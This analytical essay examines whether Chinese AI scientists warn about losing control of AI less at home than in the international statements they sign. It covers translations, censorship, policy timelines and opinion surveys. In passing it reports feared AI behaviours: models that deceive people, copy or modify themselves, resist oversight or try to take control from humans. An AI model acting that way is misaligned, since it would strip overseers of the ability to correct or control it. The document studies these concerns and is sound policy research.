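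Both reports include the statement's brief warning about loss of control. Tsinghua AIR warns that increasingly autonomous systems "may go out of control" (可能出现失控), and Tsinghua University warns of "the potential loss of control". The statement's own warning has no "may" or "potential". Since both reports add the same hedge and cover the same points in the same order, their writers probably worked from a shared press release.

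Tsinghua AIR also printed the full statement in both languages. The demands are the same, but the two versions differ in how alarming they sound.

| English | Chinese, with a literal rendering | More alarming |
|---|---|---|
| "Some damage is now likely" | 已难以避免 ("already hard to avoid") | Chinese |
| cyberattacks are "already upon us" | 已近在眼前 ("already close at hand") | English |
| "significant damage is likely" | 可能造成重大损害 ("may cause major damage") | English |
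| "millions of lives" | 数千万条生命 ("tens of millions of lives") | Chinese |
| "trillions of dollars" | 数千亿美元 ("hundreds of billions of dollars") | English |

The last two rows look like translation mistakes. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and hundred millions, so translators can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. One figure went down, but the number of deaths went up, and someone trying to make the statement milder would not have raised it.

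A footnote defining "non-state actors" differs more substantially. In English, the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities". In Chinese, it means 未经政府授权的行为者, "actors without government authorisation". A private company that hacked on a government's behalf would probably count under the English definition but not under the Chinese one. This matters a little because the statement's main forecast is about what non-state actors will soon be able to do.

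In these three cases, translation into Chinese did not remove the warnings about loss of control, and the most serious omissions were in English. But the comparison only includes texts that were published in Chinese, so it would miss any warning that an editor had blocked altogether. Three cases are also too few to show whether most translations follow this pattern, and the scientists may never have checked the wording.

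### "Safety" or "security"

Anquan (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", so a translation can mislead even when it leaves nothing out. In the People's Daily interview, Zeng said 安全必须是发展超级人工智能的“第一性原理”. China Daily's translator used "safety", which is clearly right because the surrounding answers are about alignment and control. If the translation were "Security must be the first principle of developing superintelligence", Zeng would sound like an official worried about threats to the state. A foreign reader might then conclude, only because of the translator's choice, that he warns about one danger abroad and another at home.

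Tsinghua AIR's English notice about the Beijing meeting, *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), calls the event the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue" and describes it as a forum on "AI security". It doesn't mention red lines or loss of control, so a reader could think the meeting was about cybersecurity. The translation was probably careless, since the notice also calls BAAI, the academy that co-hosted the meeting, the "Institute of Wisdom", an overly literal version of part of its Chinese name.

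Translating 安全 as "safety" rather than "security" can also hide a difference between what a scientist tells Chinese audiences and what he signs internationally. Near the end of the interview, Zeng used the Party formula 统筹发展和安全, which China Daily translates as "the coordination of development and safety". The Global AI Governance Initiative has a similar phrase, 发展和安全并重, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs officially translates as "equal emphasis on development and security". The ministry's choice fits the context, because the Chinese sentence begins with a vision of common security among states. With "safety", the formula sounds like a promise to prevent AI accidents. Zeng had already explained the danger at length, so the translation made little difference in his case. If another scientist's only remark on risk were the Party formula, the same translation would make him appear to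 have repeated the IDAIS warnings.

Sometimes a translator needs both "safety" and "security" for anquan (安全) in the same sentence. The Ditchley signatories wanted auditors to check developers' "information security and model safety", which in Chinese is 信息安全和模型安全. The London statement uses both "biosafety", which usually means preventing accidents with dangerous organisms, and "biosecurity", which means keeping them from people who would misuse them. The Chinese for both terms is 生物安全.

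Some Chinese organisations translate *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". In July 2025, several institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, released a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies at the World AI Conference. The Chinese title uses *anquan* once, but the English title, as reproduced by the cybersecurity news site Secrss (2025), is "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework". The revised commitments added the risks of the most advanced AI, so "security" alone would have been too narrow.

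Word order is also a poor guide to priorities. CnAISDA's usual English name puts safety first, reversing the Chinese order. This is weak evidence that the network stresses safety for foreigners, because I-AIIG, Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, has used both orders in English, each time on a page about an AI safety meeting. In March 2026 it called the network the "China AI Development & Safety Association" (I-AIIG, 2026), and in July it used the usual order in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

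## Whether censorship explains the difference

China's most tightly supervised media have covered the risk of losing control of AI. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan both described it in People's Daily in 2026, and CCTV quoted Zeng on it that September. A simple ban therefore can't explain why some scientists say less about the risk at home than in the international statements they sign. Censorship could still have subtler effects. Scientists may hold back out of caution, editors may cut the bleakest sentences, or the subject may have opened up only after Party leaders raised it. The last possibility is the easiest to test, by comparing the dates of the policy documents and the interviews.

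### How limits on speech reach a scientist

Much of what outsiders know about how the censorship system works comes from the political scientist Anne-Marie Brady. Her *Guiding Hand* (2006) drew on a classified journal in which the Party's Central Propaganda Department told media staff what to stress and what to avoid between 1990 and 2003. The details may have changed since then, but Exovera's newer *Engineers of the Human Soul* describes a similar chain of command, in which the Central Committee sets policy, the department manages it, and Party branches receive the guidance.

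The department mostly issues guidance and leaves others to enforce it. Its officials brief editors at regular "update meetings", send out a bulletin on forbidden topics and correct wording, and telephone them about urgent matters. At the time of Brady's study, CCTV's senior editors had a red telephone for such calls. Retired officials and journalists also each watched a particular newspaper or station and reported back on what it carried.

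Much of the remaining censorship comes from editors' fear for their jobs. The department can authorise the hiring and firing of senior media managers, and senior editors answer for any political mistake. Brady found that this made them extremely conservative, so an editor might cut a warning about AI even if nobody had forbidden it. Propaganda officials also advised television editors to be very careful about guests, topics and questions. If that advice still applies, the CCTV presenter who interviewed Andrew Yao in July 2026 may have avoided asking about danger, though there is no evidence of this.

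Two of the standing instructions Brady describes would discourage warnings about AI. Editors were to concentrate on positive news and avoid discussing problems that nobody could easily solve. Loss of control is clearly such a problem.

The instruction may have lapsed, but more likely officials see AI differently. Brady's examples of forbidden problems include the gap between rich and poor, the flow of capital out of China and the political influence of the wealthy. All of these reflect badly on the Party's rule, whereas people would mainly blame a runaway AI system on the company that built it.

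Scientists' employers could also restrict what they say. The propaganda system covers education and science as well as the media, and has officers in Party branches throughout these institutions. A university could ask a professor to clear an interview in advance, or discourage a trip to a meeting abroad. There is no public account of whether Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences did either with any of the six scientists. But a need for institutional approval would apply to a statement signed with foreigners as much as to an interview with a Shanghai newspaper, so it doesn't obviously explain why a scientist would be bolder abroad.

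### Treating insiders and outsiders differently

An old Party rule, 内外有别 (*neiwai youbie*), "treat insiders and outsiders differently", might supply such a reason. Brady's earlier article, *Treat Insiders and Outsiders Differently* (2000), gives a longer version that adds "be strict internally, relaxed to the outside world". The rule concerned the management of foreigners in China. Officials spoke publicly of friendship, but in internal documents they treated the same language as part of a strategy of control.

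The rule also shaped propaganda. Lyhne-Gold writes in *External Propaganda* that after 1949 the Party ran separate messages for Chinese and foreign audiences because it saw the two as fundamentally different. Keeping the messages separate was fairly simple while domestic radio stayed in China and foreign-language magazines went abroad, but the internet made it much harder. A commentary in People's Daily admitted that the internet and globalisation had "challenged" the old thinking, but still expected the rule to guide China's communication with foreigners.

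Officials apply the rule in military propaganda. Army spokespeople stress China's readiness to fight for its interests when they speak in Chinese and its wish for a peaceful rise when they speak in foreign languages, according to the Wilson Center's *China's Foreign Propaganda Machine*. Authorised speakers deliver both messages, and each message suits its audience.

If officials handled AI in the same way, foreigners would hear about shared danger and cooperation while Chinese audiences heard about growth. Zhang Ya-Qin's statements fit this pattern quite well, since he stressed safety more on CGTN than in Global Times. Zeng's People's Daily interview doesn't fit, because the version for foreigners was milder. Zhang's own institute also published IDAIS statements in Chinese, which doesn't fit either.

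The rule also leaves out an opposing pressure on what Chinese citizens tell outsiders. According to the same Wilson Center article, the Xi government pushed those with foreign connections to "sing with one voice". If officials objected to talk of human extinction, they would have at least as much reason to stop a scientist from signing a public statement about it with foreigners as from mentioning it in a Chinese lecture.

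### Leaked and published instructions

A leaked order would be the best evidence of a ban, but searches turn up no leaked instruction to Chinese media about loss of control, extinction from AI or calls for a pause. Leaks on other subjects are common. VOA (2021) reported that China Digital Times, a US-based news site, had published hundreds of directives since 2010. After floods in Henan, for example, officials told the media to shift their attention to the recovery.

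Many of these orders are meant to reduce coverage without forbidding it. One from January 2020, reproduced in China Digital Times' *Minitrue Plus Five* (2025), required journalists covering attacks on medical staff to follow the authorities' information, play the story down and avoid linking it to related cases. An order about AI risk might well look similar, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from an editor's lack of interest.

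The absence of a leak is weak evidence that no order exists. China Digital Times cautions that officials sometimes give instructions orally, that the published wording may be inexact, and that some orders apply only to one place or industry. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a much larger leak of 718 directives to the video platform LeTV, but these date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject. A similar leak from 2023 or later would be much more informative.

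Some published rules could affect warnings about AI without mentioning them. In December 2023 China's internet regulator issued guidelines that included limits on pessimistic posts, according to *China's fears over the economy and its Gen Z 'lying flat' have* (Confino, 2023). Index on Censorship also describes a campaign against content that spreads panic or exaggerates negative feelings. A video predicting that AI will destroy humanity could break such a rule. However, the three censored influencers Index describes were known for videos about the cost of living, lucrative degrees and travelling as a contented bachelor.

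There is better evidence of control over discussion of AI and jobs. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and robotaxis became a leading topic on Chinese social media. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that he also heard drivers had staged a kind of strike by booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he found no trace of it online. He thinks censors may have removed the discussion, or the story may have been only a rumour.

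Officials have since been fairly open about how they want people to feel. Sheehan cites an article in the official Science and Technology Daily which argued that "technological anxiety", like AI, must be controllable, and told online platforms to stop warning people that they would fall behind if they didn't use AI. Tseng (2026), in *CCP Tightens Media Censorship as Economic Woes Deepen*, reports internal directives that made graduate unemployment and other economic troubles "sensitive content". But Tseng relied on unnamed journalists, did not describe an order about AI, and wrote for The Epoch Times, which is fiercely hostile to the Party.

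Chinese journalists can evidently report that AI is replacing workers, though officials want them to do it calmly. CCTV reported that AI was already doing 60 per cent of data annotation, or labelling data for training AI, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Job Mirage* (2025). Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* describes a series on labour protection in the state-run Workers' Daily, which covered job losses blamed on AI.

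### Policy dates and interview dates

If censorship explains the difference, loss of control should be missing from the most controlled outlets, and scientists should discuss it widely only after Party policy has changed. The first prediction is false, at least for 2026. The second has a precedent in how China's propaganda system handled SARS. Editors suppressed early reports of the disease from late 2002, when China was changing leaders. Once officials gave the signal in April 2003, the media covered it constantly, and every report had to follow the central line.

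The table compares the main policy texts with what scientists had told Chinese audiences. It includes three minor documents, from 2021 and 2024, because they change the result.

| Date | Policy text or event | Loss of control or extreme risk | What scientists had said since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's committee | human control as a goal | Fang Binxing warns of disaster (2020); Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen's paper on AGI (2021) |
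| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | human control as a goal | Zeng defends the pause letter in Wenhui Daily (May 2023) |
| February 2024 | Security requirements for generative AI | names AI that deceives people or copies itself | – |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | asks for oversight of AI anquan, without naming a danger | Zhang Hongjiang on extinction (March); Yao at the World AI Conference (July) |
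| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | names AI that tries to take control from people | – |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "controllable" AI as a goal | Zhang Ya-Qin in Global Times (March) |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | names loss of control and the threat to human survival | Yao and Zheng Nanning at the World AI Conference (July) |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | human control as a goal | Zeng in People's Daily (January) |

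Xue's People's Daily interview and Zeng's CCTV appearance both came after the last row.

The scientists clearly spoke first. In 2020 Fang Binxing, the computer scientist often called the father of China's internet firewall, wrote that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves, which would lead to disasters for humanity. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates the passage. Fang probably knows as well as anyone what Chinese censors allow.

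Yao also began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, according to Sheehan, and spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023. In June 2023, four months before Xi's initiative, BAAI held a full-day forum on the safety of the most advanced AI. Chinese scientists could therefore discuss extreme risks in journals and public talks, and to some extent in a Party newspaper in Shanghai, before the country's leaders began to talk about human control of AI.

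The prediction fits national media better. The plainest warnings in People's Daily and on CCTV all came after Framework 2.0, which experts drew up under the internet regulator's guidance. Perhaps editors at the top outlets waited until loss of control had appeared in an official document. But it had already appeared in September 2024, in a text the regulator oversaw, and Zhang Ya-Qin's Global Times interview six months later contained nothing about it. In July 2025, two months before Framework 2.0 appeared, Global Times' website used the phrase "loss of control" in the first paragraph of its report on the Shanghai statement.

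Other events explain the timing at least as well as official permission does. Peng Fei asked Zeng about an open letter from October 2025, and CCTV reported on an actual break-in by an AI agent. AI systems also became far more capable over these years. There are too few interviews to separate the effect of official permission from the effect of the news.

The scientists may also have influenced the Party. Xue chaired the ministry committee that called for human control in 2021, two years before Xi did. Zheng publicly warned about self-improving AI three months after he briefed the Politburo. He may have waited for permission, or he may have already told the leaders his opinion and seen no reason to keep it private.

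Even the technical standards went further than the leaders did. The February 2024 requirements told companies to be careful with AI able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", in Wasil and Durgin's translation. This warning overlaps with much of the Beijing red lines, which came out a month later. The rest of the document is largely about data, political content and other everyday problems, so the warning doesn't show that these risks were the drafters' main worries.

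The leaders' language has remained general. At the April 2025 study session, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the official account does not describe AI escaping control. He came closer in his Shanghai speech, printed in People's Daily (2026), when he asked about thinking machines. The conference's final statement, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), repeated that AI must always remain under human control and called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. It also warned of "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, mainly to power, finance, transport and telecommunications.

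Leaders described human control as something to preserve. In interviews published in the Party's own newspaper, Zeng and Xue went well beyond this and explained how people might lose that control. Editors therefore allowed them to do more than repeat official wording.

Officials' speeches appear to be filtered more heavily. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 World AI Conference, and Concordia AI's staff heard the speech in person. The published summary mentions that AI's risks are "drawing widespread attention" and that people should always control AI. According to Concordia, Li discussed some of these topics in more depth, but the government did not publish his full remarks.

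### What censors delete and what people hide

Research on Chinese social media gives another reason to doubt that scientists' warnings are a natural target for censors. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from nearly 1,400 websites in 2011 before censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13 per cent of the posts across 85 topics.

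Censors were not much more likely to delete harsh criticism of the government than praise of it. They were far more likely to delete posts about protests and other events that could bring people together, even when those posts supported the government. In a later experiment, the three researchers opened accounts on 100 sites, submitted their own posts and found the same pattern.

By this standard, censors are much more likely to target angry taxi drivers than a professor's warning about superintelligence, which asks no one to go out on the street. They might treat a campaign to stop a Chinese company from training a model differently. The comparison is limited because the first study is from 2011, before Xi came to power, and concerned ordinary users' posts that censors removed after publication. Newspaper editors can reject a passage before publication, and propaganda officials hold them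 to a stricter standard.

Self-censorship is harder to study because it leaves no deleted text to examine. Researchers have measured it with list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. People in one group see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing trust in the government. If people in the first group agree with 2.0 statements on average and those in the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of people probably agree with the sensitive one. Researchers then compare this estimate with the share who agree when asked directly.

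Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran four such experiments in an online survey in China. Direct questions produced 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points more support for the regime than the lists. The gap was larger among wealthy, urban and young people. The six scientists are wealthy and urban, but not young. Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found over 90 per cent support for the Communist Party when they asked directly, and between 50 and 70 per cent when they used lists.

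Many Chinese people evidently hide political opinions, even in surveys. But none of these researchers studied AI scientists, and they asked about support for the regime, a far more dangerous subject than AI risk. Someone who conceals doubts about the Party may feel free to voice worries about superintelligence, especially once Party newspapers have published the same worries. A list experiment also estimates only a group's average, so it couldn't show what Yao or anyone else privately thinks. Researchers could use one to ask several hundred Chinese AI scientists whether they expect people to lose control of AI, and compare the result with direct answers.

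### Praise, blame and subjects that never come up

Censorship can also affect what scientists say alongside a warning. A scientist may be free to say that AI could escape control but feel obliged to praise Chinese policy in the same interview, as Xue did at length. Readers still hear about the danger, which they would not if the claim were banned, but they may take it less seriously.

Articles by officials show the expected framing. Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026) translates a long piece that Miao, a former industry minister, wrote for People's Daily in March 2026. Miao quoted Xi near the start of each of its three sections. He covered China's achievements first, then industry, and risk last. Even so, he wrote that the possibility of AI causing systemic risks was "continuously expanding". He was more reassuring about jobs,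 and argued that AI had not yet replaced workers on a large scale.

Official Chinese messaging routinely praises China and criticizes its rivals. During the July 2026 conference, Global Times distributed a commentary abroad titled *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026). *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi used the conference to object to the "overstretching" of national security. When Zeng praises Xi's initiative or Peng complains about developed countries racing ahead, they are repeating familiar themes. They may also believe what they say, since a Chinese scientist can sincerely think that American companies are reckless.

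The regulator still wants cheerful coverage. In March 2026 it co-organised a media forum whose theme included the "production and dissemination" of "positive energy", according to Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026). This pressure could easily lead an interview to cover progress more and danger less, without an editor rejecting any particular claim. The space a Chinese interview gives each topic is therefore a poor measure of what the scientist cares about.

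An outright ban is much more likely to cover the state's own use of AI. In March 2025 the regulator released standards that require companies to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. China Media Project found that one set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The standards apply to chatbots, not professors, but they give a good idea of which subjects officials consider dangerous.

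The 2025 call for red lines, which five of the six scientists signed, warned of systematic human rights violations. But in their newspaper interviews, neither Zeng nor Xue is on record as warning about governments using AI to watch or control their own people. Censorship, or fear of it, is a much more plausible explanation for that omission than for any silence about superintelligence.

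## Whether audience or real disagreement explains the difference

If the scientists tailor their remarks to the audience, one person's emphasis should change with the venue and the question, inside China as well as abroad. Andrew Yao's emphasis changed between two appearances at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2024, opening a meeting on AI governance where danger was part of the agenda, he said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves. Singer and colleagues quote him as adding, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Two years later he gave an interview to a television presenter, and CCTV's summary of it was all about progress.

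He probably hadn't changed his mind in between. According to MIRI, in June 2025 he warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". He also signed the London statement only three months before the CCTV interview.

Zhang Ya-Qin changed his examples between two Chinese audiences within one year, from deepfakes for newspaper readers to models that resist oversight for scientists.

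Xue Lan and Zeng Yi do not seem to save their warnings for foreigners. Both spoke at Senator Sanders's meeting in Washington in April 2026. Zeng said there that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, much as he had told People's Daily in January. MIRI quotes one line from Xue, in which he called international agreements on AI "fragmented". He was much more direct about loss of control in People's Daily three months later, though he may have been just as direct elsewhere in the Washington discussion.

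### The charge that the warnings are for foreigners

A harsher version of the tailoring explanation is that Chinese talk about AI danger is a performance for foreigners. Thomas Mahnken, who runs an American defence think tank, went further when he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025. Representative Johnson asked whether too much attention to safety could slow America down. Mahnken replied "Absolutely" and said he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong. He suspected that there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

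Mahnken offered this as a suspicion, without evidence, and it was already wrong. Ten months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had described mounting evidence from research papers, public statements and government documents that Chinese scientists and officials shared the concern about extreme risks. Singer and colleagues note that after the Party's July 2024 decision on AI oversight, a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily in favour of research on "frontier safety technology".

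A skeptic who accepts that the conversation exists but thinks it insincere is harder to refute. Logogram replies that the warnings it collected were mostly for Chinese audiences, so if they were meant to fool foreigners, their main effect has been to make Chinese readers more worried about AI. I find this convincing for the three scientists Logogram studied, but it doesn't settle the matter for Yao, who gave his plainest warnings at conferences with many foreign guests.

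Logogram also says that some Chinese experts may talk about safety mainly to join a global class of far-sighted technical thinkers, and that this is more likely when a scientist took up the subject recently and has little of substance to say about it. Huang Tiejun does not fit that description well, because he has written about superhuman machines since 2015.

More Chinese companies have also made safety promises at home than abroad. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Singer and colleagues count one Chinese signatory at the time, Zhipu, and two more by February 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version organised by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. If the promises were meant to impress foreign audiences,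 one would expect more companies to have signed the international version. But the domestic version may have been hard to refuse with a ministry behind it, and a promise doesn't show that a company has changed how it trains its models.

Statements by China's leaders about loss of control also reach domestic audiences. MIRI quotes Xi as calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai. The phrase names the danger as well as the goal of human control. He was addressing an international conference, but People's Daily printed the speech for readers at home.

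### CnAISDA's two audiences

Yao, Xue and Zeng all have a role in CnAISDA, China's network for international AI safety work, which gives them good reasons to speak differently to foreigners and to officials. The network debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and bodies under the industry ministry. According to Singer and colleagues, its main job is to represent China to other countries' AI safety institutes, and it also advises the Chinese government.

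Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff or budget in its first months. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA did not test models itself, and its website was only in English.

Foreign institutes want to hear that China takes catastrophic risks seriously, so Chinese representatives have reason to talk about those risks. The Chinese government's immediate priority is economic growth, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network largely because it wanted a part in global discussions. Ministers would probably pay more attention to an adviser who argued that safety will let the industry keep growing than to one who spoke only of extinction. Scientists can sincerely believe both the warnings they give abroad and the economic case they make at home.

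One member of the network may be there to promote growth. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, has done little work on AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have joined to balance the members who care most about safety.

In Paris, CnAISDA presented a document in English and Chinese. Both versions call for early warning about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks" (灾难性或生存性风险) to humans. The Chinese text is no milder on this point, but the network wrote it for an international event. The network's leaders don't publish what they tell ministers in private, which would be much better evidence.

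Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the best-known public champion of CnAISDA, is willing to disagree with foreign experts when writing for foreign readers. In an English article for the South China Morning Post announcing CnAISDA's launch, she disagreed about open-source models with Yoshua Bengio, her fellow signatory of several IDAIS statements. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. China has many of the leading open-source developers, so she was also defending a national interest.

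### What Chinese readers want to read

Many Chinese readers care about the danger of AI, though scientists who suit their message to the audience might play it down because they think these readers don't care. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four long American essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Two of the essays, "AI 2027" (a scenario of a race to superintelligence) and one on AI's dangers by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each attracted more than 20 Chinese pieces and probably over a million readers. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

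About 85 per cent of the pieces took no position on the essay they described, but many were urgent in tone. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

Most of what Chinese writers cut from the American essays was about China. Only 43 per cent of their pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay that kept his general discussion of the risks but left out the paragraph naming the Communist Party as a threat. AI Frontiers attributes most such cuts to individual writers and editors, and suggests that some of them expected readers to prefer technology to geopolitics.

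These are readers of technology accounts and financial sites, and they may open an article without believing it. State-affiliated outlets hardly covered the four essays. So a scientist who warns about superintelligence on a science platform is addressing an audience that already reads about it, but a television presenter could reasonably assume most viewers would rather hear about robots and jobs.

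### Chinese experts who reject the international framing

Some Chinese experts really disagree with how the IDAIS signatories talk about AI. Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for AI, told a Chinese business publication that the race to general AI is also a struggle to control the narrative. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* translates the interview. Zhu objects to a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which only countries with vast data, computing power and advanced chips can succeed. He thinks this narrative discourages investors and researchers elsewhere and draws international capital to American companies, which then pull further ahead. He wants China to try other routes, such as modelling human cognition and learning from little data.

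Zhu was not discussing loss of control, so the interview doesn't show that he dismisses it. But he has less reason than Zhang Hongjiang to expect dangerous systems soon. Zhang fears self-improving AI largely because he expects bigger models to keep getting more capable, while Zhu thinks building bigger models is only one of several approaches, and perhaps not the best.

Dong Ting's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), which appears on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), challenges the warnings themselves. It begins with Geoffrey Hinton's speech in Shanghai in July 2025. Scientists and officials from many countries nodded as Hinton said that AI might threaten humanity's survival, then went back to competing. Dong asks why a threat to everyone's survival doesn't unite people, and answers that defining AI risk has itself become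 a competition.

According to Dong, nobody can prove whether the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. Talk of existential risk from "frontier models" makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe prefers "trustworthy AI", which suits its experience as a regulator. Dong treats China's slogan that AI safety is a global public good the same way, as a challenge to Western dominance. The Venice signatories, including Xue, had used nearly the same phrase as the title of their statement.

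Dong's argument is better at explaining why people describe AI risk as they do than at showing whether their descriptions are accurate. An American company may profit from talk of existential risk even if the risk is real. Dong partly concedes this by saying that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the danger. Dong disagrees with the IDAIS signatories mainly about the remedy. They want countries to agree on common red lines, while Dong thinks a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary and would instead let different systems of governance compete.

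Dong published this article in English, in China Daily, for foreign readers. If Chinese writers expressed their scepticism only to Chinese readers, we would expect the article to have appeared in Chinese instead.

The government also seems to accept the danger more readily than some of the proposed responses. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. It also notes that China's new safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own development. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone with that view can prepare for loss of control and still think a pause would be a mistake.

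### How a doubter can sign

A scientist can sign the IDAIS statements without expecting disaster. The Ditchley signatories wrote that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both agree with that sentence. The first might mention the danger only now and then in interviews without hiding anything, while the second would probably talk about little else.

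The timing in the statements is just as flexible. Logogram reports that Huang has long expected AGI in about 2045, which is later than many American researchers expect but still fits the "coming decades" of the Ditchley text and the "lifetimes" of the Beijing one. He also signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, which is odd if the danger is more than twenty years away. He may have been thinking of nearer problems, since he also worries about the slow damage from AI-generated text, which he compares to pollution from chemical fertiliser.

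Signing the red lines requires even less agreement about the future, because they are rules. A person can support a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without approval while doubting that any system will soon be able to, just as people support fire regulations for buildings they don't expect to burn down. Zhang Ya-Qin could sign and still believe that researchers will solve the technical problems.

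Real differences in degree of concern could explain why some signatories usually sound mild. This explanation doesn't fit Yao very well. He told a Shanghai audience that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing, and someone who signs out of mild concern doesn't talk that way. The explanation fits Huang better, because his statements at home are mixed.

### What surveys find

Chinese people are unusually optimistic about AI. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, cited in the New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026), 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

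People can be optimistic about AI and still worry about it. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, about 865 Chinese respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they leaned towards agreeing with statements about both its benefits (5.24) and its risks (4.56). They agreed more strongly (5.49) that machines must never decide whether people live or die without human control.

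CISS, the Tsinghua centre that published Dong's article, asked about loss of control more directly. Its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 and asked how much each of 17 problems threatened China. The table shows five of them.

| Threat to China | Average score out of 5 | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 59.7% |
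| False information and manipulation online | 3.21 | 42.0% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34.4% |
| Uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence | 2.86 | 29.5% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 24.6% |

Uncontrolled AI came thirteenth by average score, but respondents rated it above nuclear war, and nearly three in ten considered it a serious threat. Respondents were more worried about people using AI or the internet to do harm. A scientist who wanted to address the public's concerns would therefore talk about false information first, as Zhang Ya-Qin did in Global Times. However, the question was about threats to China, and people might answer differently about threats to humanity.

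Elite students were less worried. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent thought that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Only 17.3 per cent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 63.7 per cent were not. More students opposed a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems (43.3 per cent) than supported it (35.2 per cent). Corvino and Li cite an American poll in which around 60 per cent supported a similar pause.

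Still, 85.3 per cent of the students said the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 60.7 per cent rejected the idea that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most, followed by existential risk. Zeng's and Xue's newspaper interviews do not mention state surveillance, and the omission is more noticeable because at least some Chinese audiences care about the subject.

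The students gave their WeChat accounts to receive payment, which might have made some of them cautious. But Corvino recalled that the students he met seemed quite unworried about taking part.

Experts may be relaxed because they expect powerful AI to arrive late. In a 2023 survey by Zeng's research centre, which Corvino and Li also cite, 76 per cent of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI", meaning human-level AI and beyond, was achievable. Most of them didn't expect it before 2050. The centre separately asked a Chinese sample about the pause letter, and 27.4 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng had signed that letter and defended it in Wenhui Daily, even though his view was in the minority at home.

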